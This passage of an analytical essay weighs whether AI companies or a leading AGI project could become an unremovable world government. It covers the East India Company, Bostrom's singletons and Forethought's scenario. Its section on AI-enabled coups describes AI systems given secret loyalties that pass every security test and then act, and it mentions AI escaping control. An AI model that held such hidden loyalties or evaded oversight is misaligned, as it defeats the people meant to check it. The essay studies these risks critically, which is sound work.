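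This is a striking case of private interests steering foreign policy. The Gambia had reason to fear losing American aid, but Musk could threaten that aid only while he had the president's support, and he left government in May 2025.

Lockwood also argues that working in government while running companies made Musk vulnerable. People who objected to his government work could punish Tesla, whose market value had fallen by nearly half from its December 2024 peak by early April 2025. Lockwood still considers boycotts a poor substitute for accountability. Cameroon, Namibia and South Africa restricted Starlink in 2024, before Musk joined the government, so even fairly weak states could refuse it at that point.

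Utrata traces the problem to how companies govern themselves. Medieval kings chartered guilds, towns and universities whose members elected their leaders, whereas modern democracies mostly charter business corporations in which only shareholders vote. Cities are also corporations, so on this view the danger lies less in corporations having political power than in their having it without internal democracy.

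### A claim to speak for the future

In the last essay, Daniel Drezner argues that technology billionaires want sovereignty over time as well as land. Many invest in extending human life, and Musk and Bezos plan for settlements on other planets. Several have funded institutes that study threats to humanity's survival. Drezner thinks they have come to believe that they alone can see far enough ahead to avert such threats. That belief makes it easy to dismiss present harms and gives them a reason to seek control of the state's long-term policies.

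He is persuasive that some investors and founders believe they should guide the next thousand years, and he describes private group chats in which they mostly heard their own opinions repeated. But this belief doesn't give them the power to do so. Many scientists who own no companies also worry about AI, so funding research on its risks is weak evidence that they are trying to rule.

### Rule over sellers, applicants and users

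The AI Now Institute says in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". In its account, a few companies control the compute, data and talent behind AI, and banks, employers, courts and immigration authorities use automated systems to make decisions about people who cannot opt out. These people often don't know how the system judged them or how to challenge it.

Losing a job or a visa this way may feel very much like being governed. But the bank or agency still makes the decision, and the developer governs only to the extent that its customers defer to the software. The institute also called the industry's power inflated and fragile, partly because it saw no profitable uses for AI. That reason no longer holds up well, since the leading AI companies now take in tens of billions of dollars a year.

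Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, compares technology companies to feudal lords. "Profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism," he says in WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024). A manufacturer profits by selling goods, while a landlord collects rent for access to something he owns. In *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis* (2026), Varoufakis uses the term *cloud capital* for networked machines that produce no goods but let their owners collect rent.

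Varoufakis's standard example is Amazon. Its algorithm determines which shoppers see which products, so a kettle maker has to pay Amazon to reach customers. In an interview with the New Left Review, he argues that such platforms destroy whole markets as well as competition within them. In *Palantir and the New Order* (Varoufakis, 2026), he adds that cloud capital gives its owners "remarkable powers to modify our behaviour". He needs this last claim to show that platform owners rule people as well as collect rent from them. Without it, he is mostly describing market power. A medieval lord could judge and punish his serfs, who had no right to leave the manor, whereas the kettle maker can leave Amazon, though it would lose many sales.

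The columnist Joel Kotkin uses the feudal comparison differently in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026). He compares the companies' owners to barons and Trump to King John, too weak to resist them. He also reports that many technology executives follow their employees' politics out of fear, which fits the baron comparison poorly.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, thinks companies gain authority largely because governments don't use theirs. Universities began the research behind systems like ChatGPT, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models Stanford University tracked. Funding has also shifted towards industry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American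 private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

Most governments outside the European Union hesitate to regulate technology companies for fear of driving innovation elsewhere. The companies could restrain themselves but have little interest in doing so, and users who would benefit from restraint lack the leverage to force it. Chesterman argues that states still have the authority to act but have mostly chosen not to use it, and that they could reverse that choice.

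### The English East India Company

Chesterman compares today's companies to the English East India Company, the best-known *company-state*, meaning a corporation that also governs territory, raises armies or makes treaties. Elizabeth I chartered the company in 1600 and gave its merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it administer justice and make war on non-Christian rulers. For about 150 years it was mainly a trader, working from coastal settlements.

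As the Mughal empire weakened, the Company's troops began to decide local wars. In 1757 the Company made a secret deal with one of the Bengal ruler's commanders, defeated the ruler at Plassey, and put the commander on the throne. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The Company used the taxes to pay for more soldiers and conquer more land it could tax, and by the early nineteenth century it had more than 200,000 troops. Chesterman says it also controlled half of global trade, which is probably too high because the Company had little part in trade across the Atlantic.

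The British state gained an empire without having to pay for it. It collected customs duties on the East India Company's tea, borrowed from the Company and bought its saltpetre for gunpowder. From 1767 the Company also owed the Treasury £400,000 a year. Many members of Parliament held Company shares. Edmund Burke and Adam Smith attacked the Company's power as parasitic on the state and on individual rights, but Parliament had good financial reasons to leave it alone.

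Parliament was forced to act in 1772, when the Company nearly ran out of money soon after a terrible famine in Bengal and asked for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta. In 1784 it set up a board, led by ministers, to supervise the Company's political decisions. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833, after which the Company only governed. The Government of India Act 1858, passed after the Indian Rebellion of 1857 and 85 years after the Regulating Act, transferred the Company's territories, army and administration to the Crown.

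Parts of this history resemble the rise of today's technology companies. The East India Company acquired its powers piecemeal, and the state tolerated them because it shared the proceeds. Most users of American platforms have no vote in the United States, just as Indians had no vote in the only parliament that could restrain the Company.

The differences between technology companies and the East India Company are larger than the similarities. No technology company has an army, a charter to rule or the right to tax a province. Amazon can close a customer's account, but it can't imprison people who refuse to pay, as the Company could in Bengal. Even when the Company was at its height and governed millions of people in India, ministers in London could overrule its directors, so a company can rule abroad and still obey its own government. Chesterman thinks states could conceivably nationalise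 AI companies if they came to see them as essential and regulation failed, though he finds no appetite for it at present.

### Is influence over many governments a form of government?

Critics object that all of this describes influence rather than government. A company that wins a licence in Lesotho, a tax concession in Washington and a cloud contract in Tokyo has made three separate bargains, none of which gives it authority over the other two countries. Its competitors are also making bargains of their own. Drezner rejects Bremmer's term altogether in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*.

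His forum essay gives the best evidence for the objection. None of the world's ten most valuable companies in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one from the 2000 list was. By contrast, eight of the ten largest economies in 1980 were still in the top ten in 2025. Companies that rise and fall this quickly seem unlikely to rule permanently.

Defenders of the idea can reply that people may be ruled through infrastructure they cannot leave. A country cannot quickly move its tax records, border controls and benefit payments to another supplier, and its citizens never had a choice of supplier. If one cloud company declines and another buys its data centres, the country depends on a different company but is no freer. High turnover among companies is therefore only a partial answer.

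The reply depends on companies using their position to dictate policy. Utrata says only that it is "not impossible" that they would threaten to disable a government's cloud systems, and gives no example of a cloud company doing so. The reply also depends heavily on how long a government would need to switch providers. If it could move in a few weeks, a company that made such a threat would lose a customer and gain little. If moving took five years, the company could demand a great deal in the meantime, but only from the governments that relied on it.

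## The case that the first superintelligence project could become a world government

Some AI researchers worry that whoever first builds *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, might pull so far ahead within months that no country could successfully defy them. A government that depends on one cloud company can bargain, pass laws or spend a few years moving to another supplier, but in this scenario states would have no time to do any of these. This matters for step 3 because a world government could then gain authority everywhere at once, instead of one contract at a time.

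### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the 2000s he introduced the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation. Bostrom left open what sort of agency it would be, so both a democratic world republic and a worldwide dictatorship would count. An AI that had escaped human control and ruled the world would also be a singleton, but not a technocracy, because no human experts would be in charge.

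In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered how a race to build AI might produce a singleton. The leading project would need a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination, and would have to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but it did not turn that monopoly into a world government. Its leaders may not have wanted to, and their few bombs might not have been enough. Anyone who expects an AI project to go further has to explain why its lead would be larger or last longer, or why its leaders would be more willing to use it.

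### How the first AGI project might come to govern

Forethought applies these ideas to the first project that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). It assumes that engineers have solved the *alignment problem*, so that AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Someone then has to decide what the systems should do. AI companies already write documents, known as constitutions or model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. No document covers every situation, and people will sometimes want to change it, so someone needs the final say, most obviously the project's governing board. If the AI systems designed their own successors, the board would by default control those too.

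The second premise is an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves AI, making capabilities rise far faster than before. Forethought considers one fairly likely. If it were large enough, AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, and the project might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very rapidly or disarm other countries without bloodshed. It might also use persuasion, sabotage or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. This last ability seems the most important, because without it a rival could catch up a few months later and end the project's supremacy.

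The third premise is that nobody restrains the project in time. Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, unless the project shared its *model weights*, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. They would have to do this before the project became strong enough to ignore their threats. A government that waited for proof of the project's advantage might find that the project could already disarm it, but acting early would mean threatening war over an advantage that might never appear. Forethought worries that fear of a world government could push excluded countries to steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes.

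If all three premises hold, the project will at some point decide what happens next for the whole world. Its board could publish the model for anyone to use or hand the weights to elected leaders, but nobody could force it to do either. Forethought therefore calls the project a de facto world government, even if the board never meant to govern anyone.

Forethought considers other outcomes possible. Progress might hit bottlenecks, competitors might soon catch up, governments might coordinate a sensible response, or AI systems with goals of their own might take over. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, discussed this last danger with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if AI developers do not slow down.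 He thought developers would quite likely lose control of their systems at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion, and that no single current approach has better than even odds of preventing this.

Christiano's view is a problem for the first premise. A faster intelligence explosion would give the project a bigger lead, but engineers would have less time to check that each new generation of AI still obeyed the board. The board may therefore be least likely to control the project when the project is most likely to become a world government.

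### Speed, duration and independence from outsiders

According to Forethought, the leading project's power over everyone else would depend on three features of the intelligence explosion.

The faster AI improves, the more the leading project can achieve before others respond. The longer the rapid progress continued, the more capable the resulting superintelligence would be. A burst of very rapid progress that stopped after a few weeks might leave the project with excellent software and little else.

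The third feature is how much the project would depend on outsiders. A project that could keep improving its AI on chips it already owned would need nobody's cooperation, but one that needed new chips every few months would depend on manufacturers, electricity suppliers and the governments that regulate them. Any of these could demand concessions in return for their help, or help a competitor as well.

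Forethought concludes that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and that the evidence so far cannot rule out one that was extreme in all three respects. This is a good reason to prepare for such an explosion but a much weaker reason to expect one, because a fast explosion might still be short, and a long one might need so many suppliers that no single project could keep the gains to itself.

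### How a lead of three months could become decisive

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains why the speed of AI research matters. The leading AI companies have recently been within a few months of one another, so customers lose little by switching between them. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months would represent far more progress. A company that was slightly ahead when the acceleration began could soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

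Cotra gives no figures, but a simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose capability doubles every D months, and the second-placed company follows the same path L months behind the first. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/D) times the follower's. For a lead of three months, the results are:

| Time for capability to double | Doublings in three months | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
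|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 1.5 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.6 months (about 18 days) | 5 | 32 times |

In every row the follower is three months behind. Only the pace of progress changes.

The size of the gap matters because the leading company would be competing with the rest of the world combined. Suppose "capability" means useful work per chip, the leader owns 5% of the world's AI compute, and everyone else is three months behind. If that lead makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable, it could do about 7% as much work as everyone else's AI combined. If the lead makes it 32 times as capable, it could do about 1.7 times as much.

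These numbers rest on several assumptions, including that a single number can describe capability. A system might be 32 times as productive at writing software but only slightly better at running a factory or predicting what a foreign government will do. Military power also depends on physical things, such as missiles and the plants that make them, which take time to build, however good the designer is.

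The rapid doubling also has to last. If capability doubled every 0.6 months for only one month and then every six months again, the gap would peak at a factor of 4 instead of 32, and would fall back to 1.4 once the follower had its own month of rapid progress. The leader would therefore have only a short time to make its advantage permanent, which is why the ability to sabotage competitors matters so much in Forethought's version.

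Finally, the formula treats the lead as a constant three months. In practice the follower might narrow it by learning from published research, hiring the leader's staff or stealing its model. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading AI companies is too weak to prevent such thefts, and that China could take the weights in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A theft could eliminate the lead in a day if the thief had enough chips to run the model. The lead could also widen, because a leader with better AI researchers would improve faster than the follower did at the same stage, unless the follower could buy access to similar systems.

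Cotra is more concerned with whether anyone could defend against the leader than with the exact size of the gap. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and repair security flaws before attackers can use AI to exploit them. This works while several companies have models of similar strength. If one company, such as Anthropic, moved far ahead, people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude*", its AI model, for protection from Claude.

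Cotra describes two ways the company could then overpower its own government. It could train its AI to obey the company or its chief executive, then sell it to the police and the armed forces. That would put the government in roughly the position of a state whose officials were all foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military. The first route looks easier, because the government would pay for the systems and install them itself. The second would require the company to build and test weapons without anyone stopping it. Her proposed remedies, which include wider access to the most advanced models, are mostly aimed at these two routes.

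### A company, a government or a group of governments

If the argument is right, who runs the first project matters a great deal. Forethought considers a private company the least likely candidate, because its home state could see the danger and step in. It therefore expects a private project would end up under government control anyway, after a hurried intervention that left other countries out. Linch, a reader replying to Cotra, similarly called partial or full nationalisation of AI companies much more likely than a company overpowering the state.

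This reasoning depends on officials understanding what they see. An inspector can count chips and read contracts, but may not be able to tell how much more capable a new model is, or whom it really obeys. The reasoning also depends on the state still being stronger than the project when it decides to act. Both conditions seem fairly likely to hold in a slow intelligence explosion, but in the 32-fold case officials might have only a few weeks to act.

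No higher domestic authority could stop a government project, though foreign governments could threaten it. A group of allied governments would probably face the least resistance. It would have more military power than any one member and fewer potential enemies, and it could include every country that makes essential chip-making equipment. Forethought prefers this option, mainly because the other members could oppose any government that turned authoritarian.

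So the candidates best placed to reach step 3 do not fit step 4 well. A board of government representatives might take advice from engineers, but its power would come from the states its members represent.

A company that did succeed would not necessarily be a technocracy either. If its AI obeyed the chief executive, Forethought thinks the likely result would be autocracy. If the AI obeyed the company's formal rules, the chief executive might still outwit the board, win it over or ignore it. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would have control, which would be plutocracy. Forethought objects that company boards are neither designed for political power nor tested at exercising it, although the English East India Company did exercise it, with discouraging results.

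### AI-enabled coups

A small group might also use AI to seize an existing state. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to stage such a coup. They argue that it could happen even in an established democracy, and describe three ways AI would make it easier.

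AI systems with *singular loyalty* would obey one person. A ruler could use them to replace soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Military robots and drones would matter most, because a head of state could press for systems that put his orders above the law. Loyal AI in civilian ministries could also help by spying on opponents and producing propaganda. Strikes would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. After a coup, the new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had supported it.

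A second way is *secret loyalty*, in which an AI system appears to serve the public while covertly working for someone else. Leaders of AI projects would have the best opportunity to arrange this. Suppose a chief executive had already replaced most of the company's researchers with loyal AI. The executive could order that AI to give the next generation a hidden loyalty, and each generation could pass it on to the next without any other human knowing. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass every security test and then carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.

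The last is *exclusive access*, where senior people in an AI project or a government might keep the strongest systems for themselves. 80,000 Hours reports a widespread belief that within a decade the leading projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking many times faster than a person. A few officials with sole access to such systems could use them to design weapons or plan a persuasion campaign, building up their power until a coup was possible.

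All three mechanisms reduce plotters' need for many participants, which has been an unplanned safeguard. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) describes a related problem for dictators, who have often chosen mediocre subordinates because capable ones were dangerous. With the security expert Bruce Schneier, he argues that AI could help dictators escape this dilemma by monitoring subordinates more closely or replacing them. He introduces the idea with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a suspicious king merges with his whole capital so that nobody remains to betray him, but then his own dreams plot against him. A real ruler who replaced every official with AI could face a similar problem, because the ruler would have to trust whoever trained it.

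A coup would give the plotters control of one country. To become a world government, they would also need power over all the others, which again raises the question of whether they could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The two arguments are most closely connected if the coup happens in the country with the leading AI project, because the plotters would then control both the most capable AI and the state that was supposed to restrain it. Forethought's main reason for discounting private companies would then no longer apply.

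### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without a coup if they were no longer needed. Jan Kulveit and several other AI researchers called this *gradual disempowerment* in a 2025 paper. The process resembles the slow build-up in the Common Dreams essay, but the paper explains the mechanism more clearly. Employers listen to workers partly because they need the work done, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxes and soldiers. If AI did the work and the fighting, employers and governments would have less reason to listen.

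A LessWrong post that maps research on the subject describes the economic part of this process. Payments for labour now make up about 55% of GDP. As AI replaced workers, more of that income would go to the owners of capital, who are a much smaller group. Competition among AI companies would not prevent this. It might move profits to chipmakers or to businesses that use AI, but these also belong to owners of capital. Governments would then collect less from wages and could come to resemble oil states, which rely on resource income and often treat their citizens badly.

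An AI-enabled coup needs a person or group who wants power, a plan and usually some secrecy, but gradual disempowerment needs none of these. Each employer that automates a job and each ministry that automates an office may have a good reason for doing so. The process could also happen in many countries at once, with no project far ahead of the rest. Gradual disempowerment is therefore more plausible than a singleton, but it supports a different part of the argument. People might permanently lose the means to remove their rulers, as step 5 requires, while the world still had dozens of separate governments.

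Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which elections continue and voters choose whichever candidate offers them the most attractive material benefits. They accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides American foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people read and believe. In time, this group could control the world's important political decisions. The scenario shows how voters could lose real power without a coup, but it is less clear why rich and powerful people in other countries would accept the oligarchs' decisions.

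### Estimates of how likely this is

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), gives the most detailed recent estimate. It puts the probability that a group of fewer than 25 people ends up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that engineers solve the alignment problem. If there were a 50% chance of both conditions being met, for example, the probability of the whole scenario would be about 12%.

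Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, a democracy's elected leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader acts without a head of government add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. Like Forethought, nonplus mainly expects a company's own government to stop it.

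That agreement is not independent confirmation, because the post first appeared in Forethought's newsletter. The figures are also personal judgements. They combine gut estimates of the final probabilities with a simple model whose inputs are gut estimates about smaller questions, and nonplus gives wide ranges. The ranking of routes seems more useful than the exact percentages, because people can examine the reason behind it. Even the 23% is not an estimate for technocratic world government, because twenty people could control the future as several rival rulers, and an autocrat who overtook the democracies might have no technical expertise.

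A much larger group of experts has rated the concentration of power alongside other risks from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that surveyed 272 international AI experts in late 2025. A *Delphi study* collects opinions in repeated anonymous rounds. In each of this study's three rounds, participants gave ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and could then change their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and exchanging reasons can clear up disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

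The experts rated 24 risks over the five years to 2030, giving probabilities for outcomes from negligible harm (1) to catastrophe (5). Each judged the severity only of risks within their expertise. Power centralisation averaged 3.47, the fourth-highest score, but the top three all scored 3.49, so the order means little. The experts estimated an 18% chance that power centralisation would cause catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as they were (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). In a separate question open to the whole panel, 23.5% chose it as one of their three greatest concerns, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

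These answers show that many specialists take concentrated power seriously, but they provide very little evidence about world government. The category included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality. A catastrophe could mean a lasting authoritarian regime, more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial losses. An expert worried about a costly monopoly could therefore have given the same answer as one worried about a dictator. Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as summaries of belief, not calibrated forecasts.

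When the experts assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate for power centralisation fell only to 11%. One participant called centralisation perhaps the most stubborn of the risks, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

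## The case that no company can rule the world

Sceptics mostly accept step 1 of the argument, that a few companies control much of AI, but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. Some point to states' ability to use force, and others to the rivalry between the United States and China or the slow spread of new technology. A more general objection is that too many uncertain things would all have to happen.

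### Force, law and territory

Every data centre is in a country whose government can refuse it planning permission or a grid connection and stop shipments of chips at customs. A company also depends on the state to register it and on courts to enforce its contracts, and police can arrest its directors. If it openly defied its government, it would have no soldiers, and its most valuable property would be in large buildings that are easy to find.

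Expanding abroad wouldn't solve the problem. If a company had data centres in thirty countries, each country's government could seize the ones on its territory. The company would have to prevail over all of these governments to rule the world, and a single strong state might be enough to stop it. Governments would also get some warning, because construction on that scale is hard to hide. This is largely why Forethought and nonplus think a company is unlikely to rule the world on its own.

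States could therefore stop a company, but they might not want to. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that governments often have more reason to rely on powerful companies than to restrain them. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe one example. The United States had a near monopoly on the flow of information over the internet and could have agreed rules with other countries, but it preferred to leave the network in private hands and exploit it for surveillance. A government that benefits in this way may tolerate a company's growth until stopping it has become very difficult, much as Parliament tolerated the East India Company.

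Reis looks instead to the researchers and engineers who build AI, because they are scarce and their employers need them. In 2018 Google's employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. Reis acknowledges that such resistance seems to have weakened since. It would presumably weaken further if AI could do the engineers' work.

The coercion argument also assumes that the company and the state are opponents. If the company's owners already steered the government, the government's army would be on their side. They would still face every other state, as the leaders of a coup would. The argument therefore seems weaker against step 2 (political authority) than against step 3 (authority over the whole world).

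### Companies as instruments of national strategy

A government that tolerates a company because it adds to national power has good reason to keep the company subordinate. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler develop this idea in their essay for the forum by Atal and colleagues. They begin with the theory of a *transnational capitalist class*, owners and managers whose interests no longer depend on any particular country. The economist Stephen Hymer proposed a version of the theory in 1974, and later scholars argued that this class was taking command of the world economy. If companies ever governed the world together, such a class would be the obvious group to organise it.

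Taggart and Schindler doubt the class was ever as united as the theory suggested, because its members were concentrated in North America and Europe. They think rivalry between the United States and China is now splitting it further. In 2017 the US national security strategy named great powers, rather than groups such as Al-Qaeda, as the main threat. The two economies were too entangled to separate, so the governments began competing for control of the connections between them, including supply chains, finance and digital networks. Technology companies own many of these connections and have become strategic assets.

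Apple has responded by trying to keep both markets and moving parts of its supply chain to India and Vietnam, but the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving production to the United States. Intel, which was struggling to sell high-end AI chips, embraced American subsidies for domestic manufacturing. Microsoft's president promised to shield the company's European operations from Trump's policies, but Taggart and Schindler doubt it can do so. They conclude that technology's richest men are "anything but independent from the US state".

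This is a strong argument against a cartel of companies ruling the world together, because a company that needs Washington's permission to export chips cannot easily ally with Chinese competitors, who have their own government to satisfy. It is less convincing as evidence that the state is in charge. Taggart and Schindler take the prominent places of Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai at Trump's inauguration as a sign that technology oligarchs are falling into line, but executives who had bought influence over the president would have had the same places.

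The essay also quotes the writer Jamie Merchant, who sees "an aspiring oligarchy overthrowing an old one by seizing government power". The old one is Wall Street, including asset managers such as BlackRock. If Merchant is right, national strategy is partly the new oligarchs' own, so following it hardly restrains them. Rivalry can also strengthen companies, since a government that fears losing to China may offer them subsidies and lighter regulation. But a company that grew this way would still face a hostile great power trying to defeat it.

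### AI as normal technology

Governments can restrain or direct a company only if they have time to act. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect governments to have decades. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies gradually.

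"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, a person's or company's decision to adopt a product, and the product's wider spread through society, called *diffusion*. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines and reorganise the work. The program AlphaZero needed only hours of playing against itself to master a game, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to train and test them without endangering other people on the road.

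Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI system can be extremely capable but have little power if nobody lets it make important decisions. They expect organisations to test AI on less important work first and to extend its authority only when it proves reliable. If so, a better model would not by itself give the leading AI project control of the economy, because thousands of organisations would have to adopt the model first, and competitors would have time to catch up.

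AI capabilities have advanced very quickly since the essay appeared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best closed models, which only their developers can run, can handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours. In May 2026 a few dozen of Google's AI agents built an operating system for $917, working from a prompt thousands of lines long. On their blog, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues questioned how much human effort had gone into the project. But they accepted that agents can now work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

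None of this refutes the original argument, which was meant to hold however fast AI methods improved. Rapid economic change would be much stronger evidence against it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American economic growth was still average and unemployment below 5%. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will determine the pace of social change.

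They have become more open to one exception, *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research. The 2025 essay rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers that AI agents had written on open-ended research questions. They plan to repeat the test with better models, which is sensible because such results can go out of date within months.

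This exception greatly limits how far the argument applies to superintelligence. Forethought's scenario begins with the kind of discontinuity that Narayanan sets aside, so we cannot use the history of electricity to predict whether it will happen. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, similarly objects to the inference that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects are gradual.

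Slow adoption of AI also wouldn't necessarily stop a company from seizing power. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded military AI from their 2025 analysis, and have since stressed that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. A company that used its own models and chips to break into other countries' systems wouldn't have to wait either, even if hospitals and factories took years to adopt the same models.

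Their better answer is that other people would soon have similar models, and they expect hostile states to match the most advanced capabilities within months. Mozilla finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models by about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles roughly every 5.5 months. The formula used earlier for a company's lead therefore gives closed models an advantage of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7 times, which is too small to let anyone rule the world. But if an intelligence explosion, the scenario that worries people most, cut the doubling time to 0.6 months, the same delay would mean an advantage of about 160 times, and the spread of similar models would offer much less protection against a dominant company.

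Widespread use of AI also doesn't give users control over it. An October 2026 report for the Decentralization Research Center, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, drew on interviews with 36 people who build or study alternatives to concentrated AI. It found working alternatives at every stage except chip manufacturing and the training of frontier-scale models. If a few companies keep control of those two stages, wider adoption could leave more people dependent on them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count concentration of power among AI's serious risks. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers partly because they think it would concentrate power further.

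### Multiplying the five steps

Someone could find every step of the argument plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. Suppose each of the five steps has an even chance of happening, and none affects the others. The probability of all five is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125,

or about 3%. A story can become more convincing as its teller adds detail, but each added claim is another way for it to be wrong.

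The steps affect one another. A company that controlled a country's AI, electricity and weapons would find it easier to gain political authority there, and a company with authority over the whole world would be much harder to remove. If the five steps always happened together or not at all, and each had an even chance, the probability of all five would be 50%. The correct method is to estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiply the estimates. The numbers below are invented to show how much the dependence between steps changes the result.

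| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Even chances | Each step helps the next | One very unlikely step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A few companies control the technology | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 2. Control becomes political authority | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 3. Authority extends over the whole world | 50% | 70% | 10% |
| 4. Experts or owners exercise it | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 5. Nobody can remove them | 50% | 90% | 70% |
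| All five | 3% | 15% | 1% |

The total in the middle column is five times higher, so the reply is a good one. But earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. A company that visibly gained political authority would alarm foreign governments, which would make step 3 harder. If one authority did come to rule the world, it would probably have the backing of a powerful state, which makes step 4 less likely. The last column is closer to what most sceptics believe. Its total is the lowest, even though its first step, concentration, is nearly certain, because the total can't exceed the probability of the least likely step.

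The multiplication is therefore more useful for showing where people disagree than for estimating a probability. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will put a much higher number on step 3 than someone who expects decades of gradual adoption, and evidence about market shares will not settle that difference. A 3% probability would not be a reason to ignore the danger, since few people would accept a 3% chance of being ruled by a government they could never remove.

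### Why correction would have to fail

Step 5 needs more explanation than writers usually give it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how AI in general might lead to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment. It defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over its future and of any realistic means of regaining it. In this account, people first hand important decisions to AI, then lose the ability to influence those decisions, and finally lose the means of taking them back. Each transition needs its own argument, because people who delegate decisions may keep the right to overrule them, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

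For companies, this means that evidence of growing power is not enough. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a widening gap between what AI can do and what society can control does not prove that control has failed, since existing safeguards may still have spare capacity. Someone who predicts permanent company rule has to explain why legislatures, courts, competitors and foreign governments would all fail to correct it, and keep failing for generations. Most writers who warn of a technocratic world government explain in far more detail how companies gain power than how they would keep it.

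The same analysis also weakens the sceptics' calculation. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards can share vulnerabilities, and that the institutions that prevent a disaster may also be needed to recover from it. For example, the same court could stop a company from gaining political authority at step 2 or remove it from power at step 5. If the company captured that court early on, both safeguards would fail together, and treating them as independent would make permanent rule look less likely than it is.

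## The case that strong technology companies protect free countries from a world state

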